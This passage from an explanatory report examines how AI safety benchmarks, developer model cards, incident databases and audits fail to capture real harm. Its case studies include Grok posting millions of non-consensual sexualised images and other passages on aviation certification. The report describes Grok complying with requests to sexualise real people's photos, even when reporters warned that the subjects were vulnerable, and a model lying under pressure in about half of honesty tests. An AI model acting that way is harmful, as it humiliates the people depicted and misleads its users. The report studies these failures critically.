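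The mix of copyright and other prompts matters to anyone using the score to choose a model. Suppose one model passes all 298 standard and contextual prompts but recites the protected text for all 100 copyright prompts. Another refuses every copyright prompt but complies with 100 of the other requests, including some for help with cybercrime or chemical weapons. Both models pass 298 of 398 prompts and score 75%, even though the first model's failures cost songwriters and publishers money and the second's could get people killed.

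The mixture can also make companies look different for no clear reason. When Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall refusal ability, 13 prompts still showed a difference between the companies. When they matched the models separately on each of the three prompt types, only one prompt did. They do not rule out real differences. The comparison covered 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic, so it could easily have missed some. The audit applies only to HELM's version of HarmBench, because the original benchmark uses a different scorer.

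### From correlations to harm

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, because competence prevents some accidents. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg after its software failed to predict that she would cross the road. Scores on a test of how well software predicts pedestrians' movements would probably correlate closely with general driving ability, but the test would still be relevant to whether the car hits people. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. They object to developers taking credit for safety work when they have only made a model more capable, but pedestrians have more reason to care how dangerous a car is than why it improved.

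The objection is stronger when a developer uses such a test to claim that a model is safer overall. The WMDP results suggest that the same increase in capability that helps a model avoid mistakes can also help a criminal who uses it. A company that reported only the tests on which scores improve with capability would leave out the people a more capable model puts at greater risk.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove a benchmark is good either. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have almost no correlation with capability. Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. Wang and colleagues at first found what looked like a trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a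 quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

A better check is whether a benchmark's scores predict outside measures. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. This is encouraging, but the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97), and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The researchers state that none of their outside measures estimates harm in actual use.

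All these methods also focus on differences between models, which can hide a danger that the models share. If every model's failure rate doubled, the rankings and rank correlations would stay the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which all the models had the same result, which is sensible for their purpose because such prompts cannot help to tell models apart. But if every model had given working instructions for a poison in answer to one prompt, they would have removed that prompt too.

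None of these studies observed harm to anyone. To estimate harm from a benchmark score, researchers would also need to know how often people make harmful requests and what they do with the answers. Suppose one model complies with 5% of harmful requests and receives 1,000 a month, while another complies with 1% and receives 20,000. The second model has the better score but gives 200 harmful answers a month, compared with 50 from the first. The number of injuries or thefts that result depends on whether users act on the answers and whether they could have found the same help elsewhere. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend using probabilistic metrics and connecting what benchmarks measure more closely to the real world.

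## Reviews of what AI evaluations leave out, and records of who is hurt

Statistical studies compare scores on existing benchmarks. To find out what is missing, other researchers have read hundreds of benchmarks and developers' reports and recorded what each one covers. Incident databases instead start with reports of harm and record who suffered it.

### What 210 safety benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues searched machine-learning, language-processing and fairness venues for papers that introduced a safety benchmark. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the coding. They stopped at 210 benchmarks, when further batches no longer showed new patterns. The sample isn't random, and they describe their exact counts as indicative.

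Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 (81%) test only for risks that their designers defined in advance, such as toxic language or known jailbreaks. Another 33 look for new forms of a familiar risk, for example by generating fresh attacks automatically, and two can reveal behaviour nobody had foreseen. Only five deal with problems that researchers in other fields have documented but safety testers usually overlook. The delivery robot's blockages are a similar problem, because wheelchair users know about blocked pavements but the company's testers never looked for them.

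Only 72 of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out. In 143 of the benchmarks, the tester sends the model a single message and judges the reply, so harm that builds up over a long conversation never appears.

In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only metric is a pass rate, which counts an insult and a working recipe for poison as one failure each. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. Of those, 14 justify the levels, for instance by citing earlier research or industry standards. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgment or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

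### Validity in 445 language model benchmarks

A benchmark can cover the right risk and still measure it badly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from leading conferences and filtered them by keyword and then with a language model. Then 29 experts made the final selection and answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect, so small differences in the review's percentages mean little.

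About 78% of the articles define what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. Alignment benchmarks are especially prone to this because they often target ideas such as "harmlessness". Of all the articles, 53% offer evidence that the benchmark is valid, 31% compare it with a more realistic setting, and only 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

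Alignment benchmarks make up 8% of this sample, so the review is better evidence about AI testing in general than about safety testing. Even a perfectly valid test of how often a model refuses harmful requests would give no information about the people who suffer when it complies.

### What developers report about social impact

Developers usually publish a report, often called a model card or system card, with each new model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 of these reports and 248 later sources, mostly studies by outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each report on each subject from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the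 result).

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies 2.64. Part of the gap arose because the researchers searched for outside studies by subject. Almost every study they found therefore covered the subject it was scored on, while a developer's report scored 0 for any subject it skipped.

Only 8% of the developers' reports covered working conditions, even though reviewing disturbing material can harm workers psychologically. Outsiders could do little to fill this gap, because only the companies know whom they employ and on what terms.

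Reporting on some subjects has also declined. Developers' average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, so companies stopped publishing figures they had been able to produce before. The trend for bias is less clear, because the score fell from 1.5 to 0.32 by mid-2025 but rose to 1.09 the following quarter, and some quarters include only a handful of models.

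The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies focus on toxic content because they worry about their reputations. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but if they are common, harm to people who will never be customers is likely to get less attention.

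Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail a report gave, not whether the evaluation was sound. They also left out effects that appear only after people start using a system, such as greater inequality. A developer could therefore score 3 on every subject without contacting anyone its model had affected.

### From refusal rates to exposure

Yu and colleagues propose a way to combine a model's refusal rate with how often people make each kind of request:

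calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real prompts that fall into a category. The prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and are combined with benchmark results for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. The last column of the table shows each result multiplied by a million.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Unrefused prompts per million |
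|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

These figures follow the paper's appendix because the main text's table swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content, and also swaps the results. The printed inputs would give about 1,500 per million for violence and about 9,000 for sexual content, but the printed results are 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. Someone who read only the main text would conclude that the model exposes people to violent content ten times as often as to sexual content, when the estimate is the other way round.

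The model fails to refuse sexual prompts about nine times as often as prompts about self-harm. People also send sexual prompts about 119 times as often, so the estimated exposure is more than 1,000 times as high.

The calculation assumes that the model would refuse real prompts as often as it refuses benchmark prompts, which may be wrong if real prompts are milder. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they want to show the pattern, not estimate risk precisely.

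### Severity, victims and injuries

An estimate of exposure is very different from an estimate of harm. Self-harm would be the greater danger in the table only if an average unrefused prompt about it did more than 1,000 times as much damage as an average unrefused sexual one. This is possible, since one person might die while many others might only read an erotic story, but the formula can't be used to determine whether it is true.

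The categories also don't identify a victim. A sexual story about invented characters may hurt nobody, while the same story about a named classmate could do serious harm. Even a dangerous answer injures someone only if a person acts on it.

Yu and colleagues take a further step with a rough estimate of what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform. Their inputs imply the following:

1. The platform receives 3.6 million queries a year, and about 1% of them (36,000) are relevant attacks.
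2. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, fails on 0.6% of those, which makes 216 infringements.
3. About 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, or 0.43 cases a year.
4. The average award is $31,591, so the expected cost is about $13,600 a year.

This method converts a benchmark score into a sum of money, but that sum measures only the platform's liability. More than 99% of the infringements add nothing to it, because the copyright owner never takes legal action. If a company used the same method for other harms, it would give the least weight to people who can't easily sue.

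Yu and colleagues come closer to measuring harm in a trial benchmark on conversations with American teenagers about mental health. The benchmark weights each scenario by a clinical severity scale and by estimates of how many teenagers use each service. In scenarios about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. However, the person at risk in these scenarios is the user, and the result is an illustration that isn't based on observed injuries.

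### Who appears in incident records

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository, collect publicly reported events that people submit and reviewers check. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that gathers reports automatically, using a broader definition of an incident.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video, drawn from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two researchers read each report and recorded who was harmed and whether they had used or built the system. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that had done neither, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image or a magazine flooded with AI-written submissions.

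Malicious use was the most common cause, playing a part in 198 incidents (40%). Users were most often harmed by hallucinations, in which a model presents false information as fact. Li and colleagues conclude that testing what a model can do mainly protects its users, and that evaluators also have to study what people do with it to protect everyone else.

An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found instead that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. This is plausible, because an image generator lets its user target someone else in a way that a faulty recommendation system does not. But the earlier researchers used language models to classify the incidents, so the difference in method could also explain some of the gap.

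The finding about non-users may be overstated for other reasons too. Journalists are more likely to report a sensational deepfake than a chatbot's bad advice to one person. When an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers kept the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the scale of the group affected, which favours harm to a community over harm to a single user. When a report didn't establish that harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case.

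The databases can't provide an incident rate, because nobody knows how many times people used these systems without incident. Even the counts are hard to interpret, because one fraudulent phone call and one event that produces millions of abusive images each count as a single incident.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X flooded Grok's account there with requests to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

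Conger and colleagues estimated how many of the images were sexualised for *The New York Times*, and AI Forensics did the same in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

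| Group | Images analysed | What counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexual poses, underwear, swimwear or suggestive fluids, on anyone | 65% | 3 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% | None given |

The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty.

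These figures don't measure how many victims there were, because one woman may appear in many images and some users may have edited pictures of themselves. But many of the people depicted clearly had not consented. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on 5 January under an image of herself.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January, and the following week said that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. By mid-January the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Grok's own app and website still produced far more explicit pictures. When nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot after the new limits, it still made sexualised images, even after they warned it that the subjects were vulnerable or would be humiliated by the pictures.

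Outsiders could count the images on X only because Grok posted them publicly. They had no comparable way to count what people made privately on the app. X has not always welcomed research on its public posts either. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch says in Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked its work on such images.

### Which evaluations would have caught it

xAI published its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) six weeks before the surge. The table shows the card's main safety tests. Where a test has two figures, they are for versions of the model with and without a reasoning step.

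| Test | What it covered | Result | Could it have revealed the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Several thousand single requests that broke xAI's policy | Answered 7% and 5% | Only if the requests included edits to photographs, which the card doesn't mention |
| AgentHarm | Malicious tasks for agents, such as fraud and harassment | Carried out 14% and 4% | Unlikely |
| Input filter | Direct requests for restricted biology and chemistry | Missed 3% and 0%, by subject | No |
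| Honesty (MASK) | Lying under pressure | Lied in 49% and 46% of cases | No |
| Weapons and hacking | Knowledge and skills that could help an attacker | Similar to other leading models | No |

The card mentions a filter against child sexual abuse material but gives no result for it. It reports no test in which someone uploads a photograph of a real person and asks for a sexualised version.

The company's safety framework was no more likely to catch the problem. xAI (2025) updated it on 30 December, the day before Musk's post. Its two numerical limits require the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie on fewer than half of the MASK questions. Millions of humiliating pictures fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk, which comes from California law and requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion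 in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

The framework also covers other risks, and xAI cites its monitoring of Grok on X there as a way to spot problems and respond rapidly. That monitoring should have worked, because the images were public. AI Forensics' first sample began on 25 December, two weeks before X restricted the feature, and about half the images in it showed people in minimal attire.

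The company could also have thought of the test beforehand. In August 2025, a reporter for *The Verge* got topless videos of Taylor Swift from Grok's video tool on the first attempt, without asking for nudity. RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, quoted the reporter in a warning titled *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. Common Sense Media (2026), which assesses technology for families, dates the sexual deepfakes on X to the same summer.

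Better use of the existing benchmarks would not have been enough. Yu and colleagues' formula, for example, would have needed a good estimate of prevalence. In WildChat, about 6% of prompts were sexual, whereas at least 41% of Grok's images were. The number of images also rose 14-fold in little more than a week. Prevalence depends on the product and on how its owner promotes it, so an estimate from one chatbot can be badly wrong for another.

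After the scandal, xAI's published tests changed less than might be expected. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reuses the refusal test from the Grok 4 card. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* lists safety domains including cyberattacks, biology and mental health but doesn't name images of real people, although its "general output safety" category might include them. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) sets out a procedure for removing intimate images, but the procedure helps only after someone has made the image and somebody has found and reported it.

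### Measuring how far a model helps people do harm

Malicious use requires a person as well as a model, so Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose testing the two together. They call what they want to measure "harmful capability uplift", the extent to which a model increases someone's ability to do harm beyond what ordinary tools already allow. An experiment needs at least three conditions: people working with search engines and other common tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The uplift ratio is

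U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

Suppose people write four convincing scam letters an hour without the model and 20 with it, so U is 5. If the model alone writes 18, the people add little, and a criminal would need hardly any skill.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to defraud anyone or build a weapon, so they have to use safe proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a proxy only if it has been shown to predict performance on similar tasks. They suggest requiring an R² above 0.25, which could leave almost three-quarters of the variation unexplained. They also want samples large enough for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They found that existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had too few participants, lacked control groups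 or used methods that don't allow comparison.

A ratio can mislead when few people succeed without help. U is 5 whether success rises from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 50%, although the second increase means ten times as many extra people can now do the harm. If nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has created a new ability. But U is also infinite if one of 20 people succeeds with the model and none of 20 without it, and a single success would fall in the AI group half the time even if the model made no difference.

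The Grok case shows how much an uplift study's result can depend on the task chosen. Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, so Grok might have added little to a determined user's ability to make one fake picture. It did much more to make such pictures easy for anyone to produce and publish. An uplift study of image quality could have produced a ratio near 1 without measuring what changed for the women in the photographs.

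Uplift also measures only deliberate harm, so it would not cover a driverless car that hits a pedestrian or a delivery robot that blocks a ramp.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks have advantages that human trials and incident records lack. Vaccaro and colleagues describe them as fast, reproducible and increasingly standardised, whereas a large human trial can take months and new models appear from week to week. They suggest using benchmark scores to predict each new version's uplift, and saving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is too high. To make such predictions, researchers would first need good uplift results for many models, which they don't yet have.

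Repeating a test can also expose mistakes in earlier results. In September 2025, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported an answer rate of 0.00 on harmful requests, a perfect score. While testing Grok 4.1 two months later, the company discovered that it had been running only the English prompts, although the test included five other languages. With all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of the harmful requests. Because the models differ, the language error may not explain the whole increase.

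Incident records exist only after people have been harmed. A small photo-editing benchmark could have produced evidence earlier. Testers could take photographs of 50 consenting adults, submit each one with 20 different requests to sexualise it, and count how often the system complies. If it complied with half of the 1,000 requests, the 95% interval would be about 47% to 53%, or somewhat wider if some photographs were easier to misuse than others. That result would have been enough to show the company that strangers could use the tool against the people photographed, although it would not have predicted 4.4 million images in nine days, because that depended on demand.

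## Studies of certification and audit: when compliance becomes the goal

xAI could test Grok against its own safety framework before a release, but nobody could count the women in the pictures until users had made the pictures. Most organisations face a similar imbalance. A compliance check has a list of items and a deadline. The harm it is meant to prevent may take years to appear, and it may happen to someone the organisation never hears from.

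### Why organisations drift towards compliance

Suppose the safety manager at the delivery robot company has two weeks free and 20 overdue safety documents. Finishing the documents would reduce the number of open items to zero. Watching the robots on the pavement for those two weeks instead might reveal that they block wheelchair users, which would add a 21st item to the list. By the company's measure, the manager would look worse for finding the hazard than for finishing the documents.

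Experience may not correct this, because a manager can leave before anyone is hurt and pass both the hazard and the orderly paperwork to a successor. If the robots have a 2% chance each year of causing a serious injury, a manager who stays for three years has a 94% chance of leaving before one happens.

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in the 1990s that organisations reshape their work so that auditors can check it. Kroll and colleagues apply this argument to safety, writing that people can come to do risk management for its own sake and that the resulting documents can become what Power called "expensive but meaningless rituals". Managers also tend to see safety work as a source of cost and delay, so effort shifts towards adding features to the product.

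A safety document can increase risk. *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022) uses the term "enabling device" for a written plan or risk assessment that allows work to start. For example, a contract might forbid a builder to dig without a risk assessment. Once the builder has one, digging can begin even if the trench is no safer. The document may also persuade people that somebody has dealt with the danger, so they stop looking for it.

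Sometimes an organisation changes a test after getting a bad result. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran an internal stress test that showed rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and a run by its customers destroyed it.

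Rewarding people for having no incidents can similarly affect what they report. Dekker (2025) argues in *Now playing* that overconfidence in incident-free records encourages employees to hide risks.

Finally, the organisation that pays for the assurance usually pays for any delay as well, while other people bear most of the physical risk. The robot company loses sales if it postpones its launch to study pavements, but wheelchair users lose their route to the shops if it launches on time. The launch can go ahead without anyone at the company being callous, because the cost of waiting appears in the accounts and the harm to wheelchair users does not.

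Kroll and colleagues support their account with case histories, including Chernobyl and the *Challenger* space shuttle. They chose these cases for their bad outcomes, so the cases can show how compliance displaces safety, but not how often it does. Official inquiries examine two of them more closely.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the first model of the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A diver also died while searching for bodies. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

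Both accidents involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. That sensor gave false readings on both flights, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the result of an 18-month investigation in which the committee held five hearings, conducted two dozen official interviews and received about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The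 committee published interview transcripts and other documents alongside the report, so readers can check much of the evidence.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested the certification had complied with the regulations. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called this "mind-boggling". The committee reasoned that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in under five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

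One flaw was that the design depended on pilots recognising an unwanted MCAS activation and responding quickly, as Boeing assumed they would. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had flown to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. Its crew regained control, but only after a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit told them to switch off the electric power to the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The committee's report also describes a ten-second test scenario, run by a Boeing test pilot and labelled "catastrophic".

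In Zave and Jackson's terms, this was a false assumption in K, the description of the world. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also argued to regulators that MCAS's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the system on the 737 MAX differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

Boeing's own employees often checked compliance, because the FAA delegates part of its certification work to the manufacturer's staff under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. The programme's lead administrator at Boeing was also the company's vice-president for safety, security and compliance. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists conflicted representation among the five main themes of the committee's report, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment. The report's chapter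 on production pressure mentions a countdown clock, similar to the screensavers that NASA gave its Space Shuttle employees before the *Columbia* accident.

Delegation is practical because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the regulator. But it means that people judge work that their employer wants to finish.

The committee's own findings weaken its argument about compliance. It says in its report that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA in several critical instances and, in a heading, that MCAS "did not meet its own design requirements". If so, a stricter check against the existing requirements might have stopped the aircraft from entering service in that form. The 737 MAX is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems that an aircraft can satisfy every rule and still be deadly, and better evidence that a certificate can reassure people when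 nobody has properly tested the assumptions behind it.

The case is also better evidence about harm in general than about harm to third parties. Except for the diver, the people who died were passengers and crew. They used the aircraft, but they had no more part in certifying it than pedestrians have in certifying cars.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked from a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and caught fire on an exposed hot pipe. All 14 service personnel on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, notes that the accident was the biggest single loss of British service personnel in one incident since the Falklands War.

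The aircraft, XV230, had a safety case, which was supposed to identify such hazards. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence (MOD) project team had drawn it up, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The work took four years, according to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for one part of the work at more than £3 million.

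Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case contained many errors and missed the main dangers. In a later speech, published as the Judiciary of England and Wales' *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave said outsourcing the work had produced a large amount of paperwork that described the aircraft as safe when "it manifestly was not".

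The inquiry traced the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Anyone who already believed this had little reason to treat the safety case as more than forms to fill in. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the finding that the safety case became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

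A long record without a disaster is some evidence of safety, but less than people tend to think. Suppose a fleet has flown 20,000 times without a catastrophic fire. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for cars, the true rate could still be as high as one fire in about 6,700 flights. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft has stayed the same. But the RAF had modified the Nimrod in several ways, including for refuelling in the air, and the fire on XV230 started after it had refuelled in flight. Earlier incidents should also have served as a warning.

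The safety case had an independent adviser, but that was not enough either. Kroll and colleagues suggest a reason from experiments on team decisions, in which appointing a devil's advocate had limited effects when the dissent was not authentic or the others saw it as a formality. A critic also needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Without these, naming the critic in the document may only make it more convincing.

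The review concluded that a safety case drawn up "with proper skill, care and attention" would have prevented the loss. It is hard to be certain of this, because an assessor in 2005 would have had to pick out the hot pipe from many possible hazards without knowing which of them would kill someone. But the review had good reasons to think a careful assessor would have done so, because there had been earlier incidents and the method was meant to find hazards of this kind.

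The Nimrod's safety case became paperwork even though its writers were using a document meant to focus on harm, not trying to satisfy an inadequate specification. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, had described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". Requiring an organisation to write a safety case does not ensure that anyone thinks about the risks.

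Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, many of which aimed to clarify who was responsible for what and to simplify procedures. The government accepted almost all of them.

### What audits miss

Investigating one accident cannot show whether the audits before it failed in an unusual way. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) looked for patterns in 44 reports on major accidents. They searched for counterfactual statements, in which investigators describe something that could have happened but did not, such as an auditor noticing a corroded pipe. By comparing these statements, they worked out what investigators expect of a good audit and how the actual audits fell short.

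They found nine kinds of failure, which they sorted into four groups:

- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
- They did not deal adequately with known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about the purpose and scope of the audit.
- Auditors paid too little attention to critical hazards, for instance by concentrating on paperwork instead of operations.

Some audits "failed silently", missing a threat while praising the organisation's performance. These may be worse than no audit, because a manager with a good report has less reason to keep looking for threats. The Nimrod's safety case also gave people what Human Factors 101 calls a false sense of security.

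The study identifies ways audits can fail but cannot measure how often they do. Every report in the sample follows an accident, so the sample leaves out sites where an audit prevented one. If half of all industrial sites had poor audits, and audits made no difference to safety, investigators would still find poor audits in about 22 of 44 accidents, and might blame them each time. Hindsight may also have biased the investigators' judgments, as it can in crash investigations.

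A more direct measure is what changes after an audit. Each finding normally leads to a corrective action, and a researcher can sort these actions by whether they altered a hazard or only a document. Suppose an auditor gives the robot company 20 corrective actions: 15 updates to manuals and forms, 3 training sessions, and 2 changes to the robots. If the company completes them all, it can report 100% completion, although only 10% of the actions changed a machine that might hurt somebody.

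Sorting the actions is hard because a new form or a training session can also reduce a hazard. Medicine has a similar problem. In *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, Lea (2025) reviewed earlier research and found that recommendations after medical accidents tended to focus on individuals' behaviour rather than on faults in the system around them. Lea also found no agreement in that research on how to judge whether a recommendation was effective. An organisation that can't tell which actions work will probably count the ones it has completed.

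### When paperwork protects people

Records and checks are still useful. The Lion Air crash might not have happened if one record had been complete. After the flight to Jakarta, the captain wrote down the warnings, but not that the crew had switched off the power to the stabiliser. The next crew therefore lacked the most useful piece of information about their aircraft, which the House committee says could have helped them identify the problem and respond.

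An American company, Xtra Aerospace, had rebuilt the faulty sensor in 2017. The FAA investigated the company after the crash and found that for almost ten years it had failed to complete and keep the records its own repair manual required. It had also not shown that it had adequate tools, test equipment or trained staff. The FAA revoked its certificate in October 2019. An inspector who had checked those requirements in 2017 might have kept the sensor off the aircraft.

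This part of the case also shows that a record may not reflect the actual work. A Lion Air mechanic supplied photographs that were supposed to document the sensor's installation, but investigators determined that they showed a different aircraft. Someone who checked only that the file contained photographs would have missed this.

Compliance checks are also easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe. The FAA could shut down a repair shop for missing records without proving that the shop had caused a crash. Partly for the same reason, regulators fined Cruise for its incomplete reports rather than for its car dragging a pedestrian. Because every company faces the same requirements, an inspector can compare many companies and visit those with the worst results.

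Some checking programmes have a very good record. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme controls the quality of work on submarine hulls. Kroll and colleagues report that since the programme began, the Navy has lost only one submarine it covers in an accident, the USS *Scorpion*. The Navy had earlier cut safety-critical work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to return it to service faster. This record doesn't prove that the checks prevented accidents, because submarine losses are rare anyway and there is no comparison group. But the one loss came after the Navy skipped safety-critical work, as we would expect if that work mattered.

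A check can also protect engineers from pressure to hurry, if managers agree in advance to obey the result. Kroll and colleagues describe the "error budget" that large technology companies use to keep their websites running. Managers set a limit on how much failure they will accept, and when a service exceeds it, engineers can delay new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult. This works partly because reliable websites make money. A rule that protected people who were not customers would need someone outside the company to enforce it.

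These checks deal with known hazards, so they would not have led the robot company to consider the wheelchair users, who were not on its list.

### Rules for frontier AI developers

New American rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, let the companies decide many of the requirements they must meet. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but leaves the choice of thresholds to the developer.

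SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to violate its own framework or mislead people about whether it is following it. The developer must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

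Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Six companies have agreed, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies may have to choose their auditors before those standards exist.

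An audit of whether a developer has followed its own framework is verification. It can usefully catch a company that skips or misreports its tests, but the result depends on what the company promised. For example, Grok 4.1 lied slightly less than half the time in xAI's honesty test, so an auditor who compared this with xAI's limit of one half would record a pass. The auditor could question whether that limit makes sense only if they were also allowed to do validation.

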